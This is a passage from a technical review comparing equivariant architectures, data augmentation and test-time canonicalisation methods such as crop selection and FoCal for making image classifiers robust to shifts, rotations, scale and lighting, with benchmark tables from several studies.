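| ResMLP | 80.0% | 96.0% | 52.8% | 78.6% |

The architectures needed different amounts of augmentation. Mirror flips and random one-pixel shifts were enough to make the convolutional networks almost perfectly robust to eight-pixel shifts. CaiT and ResMLP kept improving as the training shifts grew. When Gunasekar left the shifts out of the strongest augmentation, these two became much more accurate on centred images but hardly more robust to shifts.

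The difference reappeared on TinyImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. After training with shifts of up to four pixels, the convolutional networks tolerated shifts of 16 pixels in each direction. CaiT began to lose accuracy once the horizontal and vertical shifts totaled more than about 20 pixels, and ResMLP once they totaled more than about 14. Convolution thus helped the networks generalize from small shifts to much larger ones.

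These results are compatible with the instability that Azulay and Weiss measured. Gunasekar measured average accuracy, which misses label changes that cancel out. The software also enlarged each 48-pixel frame to 224 pixels, so the smallest shift in the test moved the network's input by 4.7 pixels. The study shows that augmentation can preserve accuracy under large shifts, but it doesn't test whether labels stay the same after a one-pixel shift of the input.

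### Stable labels or correct labels

Shifman and Weiss did test one-pixel shifts, on much larger models. AFC, the alias-free network by Michaeli and colleagues, represents the architectural approach, and DINOv2 and OpenCLIP represent large training sets. OpenCLIP is an openly published version of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images. The ConvNeXt networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. All results are for realistic shifts:

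| Model | Accuracy | Worst-case label robustness, 1 pixel | Worst-case label robustness, 9 pixels | Label consistency, 9 pixels | Worst-case nearest-neighbour robustness, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 86.45% | 69.78% | 91.60% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.29% | 89.79% | 75.18% | 92.79% | 59.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.47% | 94.35% | 85.65% | 96.33% | 65.58% |
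| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 85.37% | 65.25% | 90.54% | 57.01% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 93.45% | 84.16% | 95.87% | 62.42% |
| AFC | 74.91% | 97.28% | 87.67% | 96.57% | 89.77% |

The fairest comparison is between AFC and ConvNeXt-T, the network it is based on. At least one one-pixel shift changed ConvNeXt-T's label for 10.2% of the images and AFC's for 2.7%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 24.8% and 12.3%. The alias-free design reduced failures by about three-quarters in the first test and by half in the second, although its proof of shift invariance covers only cyclic shifts.

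Model size had a large effect too. ConvNeXt-L has the same basic design as ConvNeXt-T, but 45% fewer of its labels changed under one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 learned from far more photographs than ConvNeXt-L and was no more robust. OpenCLIP was slightly less robust than ResNet50, though it isn't quite comparable because Shifman and Weiss classified its images by their nearest neighbours and used a trained final layer for the other models. Still, the table offers little support for the idea that a huge training set is enough to make a classifier robust.

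AFC's lead over the large models depends on which score is used. It leads ConvNeXt-L by 24 points for the nearest neighbour at one pixel, 2.9 points for the label at one pixel, 2.0 points for the label at nine pixels and 0.2 points for label consistency at nine pixels. With 1,000 test images, the two nine-pixel differences could easily be due to chance.

ConvNeXt-L is 8.6 points better on accuracy but 2.9 points worse on worst-case label robustness at one pixel. If the two measures are combined in a weighted average, the ranking reverses in ConvNeXt-L's favor when accuracy gets more than about a quarter of the weight.

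A less arbitrary measure is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every one-pixel shift. Assuming again that all the published figures come from the same images, this share is between 72.2 and 74.9% for AFC, 77.8 and 83.5% for ConvNeXt-L, and 77.6 and 84.1% for DINOv2. Both large models label more images correctly under every shift than AFC does, even though their labels are less stable. For ConvNeXt-T, which is similar in size to AFC, the range is 68.1 to 78.3%, so either of these two models could have the higher share.

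Even this conclusion depends on AFC's accuracy, which is uncertain. Shifman and Weiss measured 74.91% on their sample, but they also quote the 82.11% that the network's designers reported for the full ImageNet validation set. The sample's margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. If the higher figure were right, AFC could match ConvNeXt-L.

### Comparisons at equal data or computation

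The most thorough recent comparison concerns quarter turns. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a rotation-equivariant version of ConvNeXt and trained it and the ordinary version on nine datasets, with about 3,300 to 262,000 training images each. Both networks produce embeddings of the same length, but the equivariant one has 8.4 million weights instead of 50.3 million and needs 37% fewer arithmetic operations per image.

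They tested the equivariant network with two final stages. One discards the orientation of the image, which makes the output invariant to quarter turns. The other keeps the orientation for the final layer to use, at the cost of guaranteed invariance. Averaged over the nine datasets, accuracy was:

| Network | Trained from scratch | Trained on ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 84.5% |
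| Ordinary, trained on images turned by quarter turns | 49.5% | Not reported |
| Equivariant, orientation discarded | 62.5% | Not reported |
| Equivariant, orientation kept | 67.5% | 81.6% |

The second and third rows compare two ways of pursuing the same invariance, and building it into the architecture was 13 points better than augmentation. Part of that lead may come from the training schedule. The augmented network had four orientations to learn in the same number of passes, so it trained on each one only a quarter as often, and longer training might have helped it.

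The advantage of the equivariant network with orientation kept shrank as the datasets grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line to the nine results:

gain in points = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This predicts a gain of about 14 points with 10,000 images, 4 points with 100,000 and none at about 267,000. The break-even point is a rough estimate because the datasets differ in subject and difficulty as well as size, and the largest has only two classes. Training on subsets of a single dataset would isolate the effect of size.

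After training on ImageNet, the ordinary network was 2.8 points better. Built-in equivariance may be the reason, or the ordinary network may have benefited from having six times as many weights, which help more when data is plentiful. The difference in size could also exaggerate the equivariant network's gain on small datasets, where a network with 50 million weights is hard to train. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.8 to 4.8 points.

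All these figures measure accuracy on images in their usual orientation. They show that equivariance helps a network learn from few examples, but not how often rotating a photograph changes the predicted label. Keeping the orientation added 5 points in this test because most photographs are upright, but it gives up the guarantee that would matter for rotated ones.

Built-in symmetry can also save computation on large datasets. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) built mirror symmetry into a network. Half of the network's internal values stay the same when the photograph is mirrored, and the other half only change sign. Mixing the two kinds would break this rule, so each layer processes them separately. A layer that turns 100 values into 100 others normally needs 10,000 multiplications, whereas two blocks of 50 need 2 × 2,500 = 5,000.

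On ImageNet, the larger mirror-equivariant networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones or better, with half the arithmetic. Bökman and his co-workers argue that since ordinary networks learn approximate equivariance anyway, designers might as well build it in and reduce the computation. They cite a 2023 study of earlier designs by Klee and others, in which rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of weights but took far longer to train.

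*Quick ViTs* (2025) extends the approach to quarter turns and reflections. A large transformer with this invariance, trained by DINOv2's method, matched an ordinary one on downstream tasks while using 61% as many operations. But fewer operations don't automatically make a network faster. The equivariant ConvNeXt initially processed fewer than half as many images per second as the ordinary one, and matched its speed only after Hölzl and colleagues optimised the code.

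The outcome can also depend on computation at test time. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained tiny networks to classify points in a ring by their angle, with a pattern that repeats n times per turn. The version with the symmetry built in averaged its outputs over all n rotated copies of a point. A network trained on the rotated copies, but without averaging at test time, missed the target accuracy in cases where the built-in version reached it. When that network also averaged at test time, its results were identical to those of the built-in version.

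The match is expected because the augmented network also averaged its outputs during training, so both versions performed the same calculation. It still shows that a comparison is unfair if only one method may process several copies of each test image. Adly also found that averaging over the wrong angles was worse than not averaging. The study is exploratory and uses points with two coordinates, so its numbers don't apply to photographs.

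### Which approach the evidence favours

The studies tested different conditions, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Networks with built-in symmetry have an advantage when the training set is small, but an ordinary network can match them when it is large. Enlarging a model can improve its stability as much as changing its design, so comparing a small alias-free network with a large pretrained model also tests the effects of size and data.

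For object size, tests by Altstidl and colleagues and by Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest that the result of comparing architecture with data depends on whether the test sizes lie within the training range. Neither study compared the two approaches on ImageNet's natural photographs using equal amounts of computation.

In the table, "untested" means that none of these studies compared the two approaches under that condition.

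| Condition | Approach favoured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shifts by whole pixels | Architecture | Proof, confirmed in tests |
| One-pixel realistic shifts, similar model size, stable labels | Architecture | AFC against ConvNeXt-T in Shifman and Weiss |
| One-pixel realistic shifts, any model size, correct labels | Probably a large ordinary network | ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 against AFC, whose accuracy is uncertain |
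| Large shifts, average accuracy | Augmentation, with convolution reducing the amount needed | Gunasekar, on small images |
| Upright images, fewer than about 100,000 for training, no pretraining | Rotation-equivariant architecture | Hölzl and colleagues |
| Upright images, after ImageNet pretraining | Ordinary network, by a small margin | Hölzl and colleagues, with unequal numbers of weights |
| ImageNet accuracy with limited arithmetic | Mirror-equivariant architecture | Bökman and colleagues |
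| Object sizes within the training range | Training on all sizes is usually enough | Altstidl and colleagues, on small datasets |
| Object sizes outside the training range | Architecture | Perzanowski and Lindeberg, on small datasets |
| Object sizes in natural photographs, equal computation | Untested | None |
| Label stability for turned natural photographs, equal data and computation | Untested | None |
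| Exposure, colour casts and weather | Untested; augmentation helps with exposure and colour | No built-in rival in the same test |
| Moving lamps and rotation in depth | Untested | None |

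## Correcting the image before it is classified

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still change the images it receives. Software might turn a tilted photograph upright, crop it consistently, or make several versions of it and combine the classifier's predictions for them.

### Averaging over several copies

*Test-time averaging* runs the classifier on several transformed copies of an image and averages the class probabilities. A long-established version uses five crops and their mirror images. If the copies cover a complete set of transformations, such as all four quarter turns, applying any of them to the image only reorders the copies, so the average is invariant to them.

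The average can still be wrong, because three of those four copies are sideways or upside down, and a network trained on upright photographs may mislabel them. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on CIFAR-10 images rotated by random multiples of 45 degrees. Averaging raised accuracy from 65.4% to 82.8%, but choosing one good orientation and classifying only that raised it to 93.7%.

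Averaging predictions over different sizes also has mixed effects. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that combining predictions from enlarged crops improved accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet but reduced it on sketches and other artistic renditions. Drawings often have little texture to enlarge, and a tight crop hides their overall shape.

### How much the best zoom could help

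Taesiri and colleagues also measured what a perfect choice of zoom would achieve. They resized each image to 36 sizes, with a shorter side of 10 to 1,024 pixels, and took a 224-pixel crop at nine positions in each. This gave 324 versions per image. They counted an image as correct if the network labelled at least one version correctly:

| Network | One standard crop | Best of 36 versions | Best of 324 versions |
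|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |

These figures are upper bounds, because an image counts as correct if the network labels any version of it correctly. If a network labels 200 versions "dog" and 124 "cat", the image counts as correct whether it shows a dog or a cat. Choosing the right version would require the correct label. Choosing the 36 versions also required the correct labels, because Taesiri and colleagues selected the zooms that together made the most images count as correct.

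The networks do far better than guessing, so most images contain enough information for even an old network to recognise them in some framing, but finding that framing is hard. Taesiri and colleagues tried zooms in MEMO, a method that briefly adjusts the network's weights for each test image until its average prediction over 16 altered copies becomes confident. With random enlarged crops, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, a gain of 1.4 points out of the 21 that the upper bound suggests are possible.

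No fixed zoom suits every classifier. Enlarging the centre of the image raised the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks had mislabelled, but lowered CLIP's accuracy. The ImageNet-Hard benchmark consists of 10,980 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified at all 324 zoom settings tried. The best network tested on it, an EfficientNet-L2 with 800-pixel inputs, reached 39.0% accuracy.

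### Choosing the same crop every time

For small shifts, the software doesn't need the best crop, only the same crop each time. Shifman and Weiss use this in a method called Robust Inference by Crop Selection:

1. Give every crop of a chosen size a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
2. Keep the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, and take the one with the highest score.
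3. Classify that crop.

Suppose the selected crop starts ten pixels from the left edge of a photograph of a bee. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop may start nine pixels from the edge. It contains the same pixels and gets the same score, so it is usually selected again, and the classifier receives an identical input.

Even a meaningless score can therefore work. For example, one of the two scoring functions that Shifman and Weiss tested multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, sums the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which favours large, distinct regions. Requiring the selected crop to have eight neighbours excludes crops at the edge of the image. Without this requirement, a score that rises steadily towards one side would always select the outermost crop, which changes with every shift.

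The method can fail if a shift pushes the winning crop out of the frame or brings in a crop with a higher score. Let n be the width of the image, k the width of the crop and Δ the largest allowed shift, all in pixels. Each view has n − k + 1 crop positions in each direction. Across all the shifted views there are n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions, of which n − k + 1 − 2Δ appear in every view. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be at any position, then

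worst-case robustness ≥ [(n − k + 1 − 2Δ) ÷ (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)]²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83 ÷ 87)² = 91.02%. The table compares this bound with the results for DINOv2:

| Method | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | Label, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 84.11% | 62.42% | 93.45% | 84.16% |
| With random scores | 82.66% | 94.73% | 98.68% | 89.88% |
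| With Mexican-hat scores | 82.43% | 95.14% | 98.78% | 89.45% |
| Theoretical bound | None | 91.02% | 91.02% | 42.31% |

The last three columns give worst-case robustness. The results exceed the bound because the network often gives the same output even when the selected crop changes. For the nearest neighbour, the bound alone is much higher than DINOv2's 62.42%. For the label, DINOv2 already exceeded the bound without crop selection, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement, but crop selection still reduced failures from 6.55% to about 1.3%.

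Crop selection may not increase the share of images that DINOv2 labels correctly under every one-pixel shift. Calculated as before, that share is between 81.3 and 82.7% with random scores, which is within the range of 77.6 to 84.1% for DINOv2 alone.

The 140-pixel crop discards 61% of the image's area. This lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and about 5 points for the small ConvNeXt-T. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method selects a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, as in standard ImageNet preprocessing. The bound for one-pixel shifts would then fall to (31 ÷ 35)², or 78%.

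For cyclic shifts, the method can use crops that wrap around the edges. An image shifted by whole pixels then contains the same crops as the original, so the output never changes. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% in this test. The method doesn't yet handle fractional shifts.

### Learning to find a standard pose

*Canonicalisation* means bringing an image to a standard pose, size or lighting before classifying it. It often relies on a function E, called an *energy*, that should be low for images in standard form. The software computes E for each transformed version T(x) of the image x and classifies the version with the lowest value. If it tries all eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, an upright photograph and a copy turned by 45 degrees produce the same eight versions, apart from interpolation and lost corners, so the software chooses the same version for both.

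In 2023, Kaba and colleagues proposed learning this correction together with the classifier. Panigrahi and Mondal extended the idea to ordinary networks in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024). These networks process every transformed version of the image and choose one.

The learned standard pose can be any pose, as long as it is consistent. Turning every photograph upside down would give perfect invariance but poor accuracy with a classifier trained on upright images. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, therefore added a *prior*, a training penalty that favours the poses common in the training data. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The figures with the prior come from a later test by Singhal and colleagues:

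| Method | Upright | Turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, up to 10 degrees either way | 97.0% | 57.8% |
| Augmentation, all angles | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Learned canonicaliser | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Learned canonicaliser with prior | 96.1% | 95.1% |

With the prior, canonicalisation was better than full augmentation on both upright and turned images. However, *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that Kaba and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee continuity. If two poses have nearly equal energies, a tiny change to the image can switch which one is chosen, giving the classifier a very different input.

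### FoCal: choosing the most typical version

A learned canonicaliser has to be trained for particular images and transformations. FoCal, the method of Singhal and colleagues, instead uses existing models to judge which version looks most typical. One part of its energy comes from CLIP:

CLIP energy = mean similarity to all class names − ½ × highest similarity

This is low when the image matches one class name much better than the rest. The other part comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The software adds noise to the image and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise, which should be easier for typical images. For the ImageNet tests, Singhal and colleagues used only the CLIP part to save computation. In the table, "turned" again means by a random multiple of 45 degrees:

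| Correction | ResNet-50, upright | ResNet-50, turned | ViT, upright | ViT, turned | CLIP, upright | CLIP, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 49.0% | 79.4% | 58.8% | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Learned canonicaliser from another dataset | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| FoCal | 64.4% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Correct angle known | 73.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |

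FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy by 6.9 points on rotated images but lowered it by 1.9 points on upright ones, so using it on every image raises overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of them are rotated at random angles. That threshold is about 35% for the ViT and 40% for ResNet-50.

The losses on upright images occur because the most typical-looking version can be the wrong one. For example, canonicalisation may leave an upside-down 6 unrotated because it looks like a typical 9. In a separate test of pose estimation, using the CLIP energy alone gave the correct angle for 68.9% of images, and adding the diffusion energy raised this to 89.5%.

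A different measure of typicality may work better. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared about twenty measures in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* and found that the best ones used the distance between an image's embedding and those of training images. On SI-Score's rotated objects, correcting images with such a score raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging over 16 rotations reached 54.9%, and using an energy computed from the classifier's own class scores reached only 48.3%.

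### Viewpoint and lighting

To correct the viewpoint, FoCal uses a program called TRELLIS to build a 3D model from a single image, then renders the model from other angles. Singhal and colleagues tested this on computer-generated views of 14,789 objects. Accuracy on each object's worst view rose from 12.0% to about 62%.

Most of this gain came from moving away from the worst view rather than from choosing a typical one. The worst view was the one for which the classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability, so almost any other view was likely to be better. One randomly chosen view from TRELLIS scored 56.2% on the same objects. FoCal had a larger advantage when results were averaged over easier and harder starting views, scoring 79.5% compared with 67.8%. TRELLIS had also been trained on objects from the same collection as the test objects.

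The test on real video frames has the same weakness. Singhal and colleagues selected frames in which the correct label had a probability below 0.3. Accuracy on these frames was 5.7% without correction, 38.8% with only a random rotation and 49.5% with FoCal.

In the lighting tests, FoCal searched for a correction to images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet whose colour balance or contrast had been changed. CLIP's accuracy improved by 9.9% on average for colour and 4.1% for contrast. The changes came from the same family that FoCal searched, so an almost exact correction was available. Real colour casts are harder to undo. On a dataset for colour correction, FoCal's median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a specialised method. In another test, its energy function ranked the daytime version of a street scene ahead of the night version 91% of the time, but this doesn't measure whether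 a classifier would label the scene correctly.

FoCal is also slow. Without optimisation, correcting one image on the graphics cards used in the tests took 0.47 seconds for eight rotations, 5.2 seconds for colour and 13.3 seconds for viewpoint. The rotation test used about eight times as much computation as classifying the image once. Adding five steps of the diffusion energy would raise this to about 56 times.

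### Correcting object size

Size is harder to correct than rotation because most photographs have an obvious upright position, but an object such as a golf ball has no standard width in the frame. An object that moves away from the camera also shrinks relative to its surroundings, so resizing the whole image doesn't restore the original scene.

Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, tried to correct different regions by different amounts. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps and pasted the objects back at 0.7 to 1.3 times their original size. Correcting the image itself lowered the accuracy of Swin, a vision transformer, from 77.9% to 74.7%. They attribute the drop to distortion of the image.

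An alternative method stretches and shrinks regions of the feature maps inside the network. A small added module repeatedly adjusts its estimate of the correction until the estimate stops changing. After fine-tuning on 10,000 images, Swin's accuracy rose to 78.3%. Even at 0.7 times the original size, where the model had the most room to improve, accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 75.3%. The method also changes the network and requires training, so it doesn't suit a developer who must leave the classifier unchanged.

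### When to correct images instead of retraining

Retraining is usually better if the developer knows which transformations to expect and has suitable data. Lindner and colleagues tested their canonicaliser on handwritten digits that they had rotated, sheared and resized. It reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for a network trained on such images. On a larger set of letters and digits, the accuracies were 56.1% and 82.1%. The retrained networks were also more accurate on unchanged images and did not need to run a search for each new image.

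Correction makes more sense when the developer can't change the model, or when a new camera position creates a problem that the training data didn't cover. The application must also tolerate the delay. Crop selection requires little enough computation for many systems because it needs only simple scores and one pass through the classifier, but it corrects only small shifts.

If most images are in a normal pose, the software should correct only the unusual ones. Lindner and colleagues correct only images whose energy is above a threshold, and accept a correction only if it lowers the energy. This preserved most of the accuracy on unchanged images but left some transformed images uncorrected. The best threshold depends on the share of images that are transformed, so the developer should set it using separate validation images with a realistic share.

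A fair test uses the same classifier throughout and reports results for both unchanged and transformed images. It should also compare choosing a version by energy with averaging and with choosing a version at random, using a similar amount of computation for each, to check whether the energy helps. For rotation, a run with the known correct angle separates errors in choosing the angle from accuracy lost to interpolation and missing corners.

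Test images shouldn't be chosen based on the uncorrected classifier's failures, and their transformations shouldn't exactly match the ones the correction method searches. Singhal and colleagues rotated images by multiples of 45 degrees and searched the same eight angles, so one candidate was always upright. With those angles, a photograph tilted by 20 degrees would still be 20 degrees off after the best available correction.
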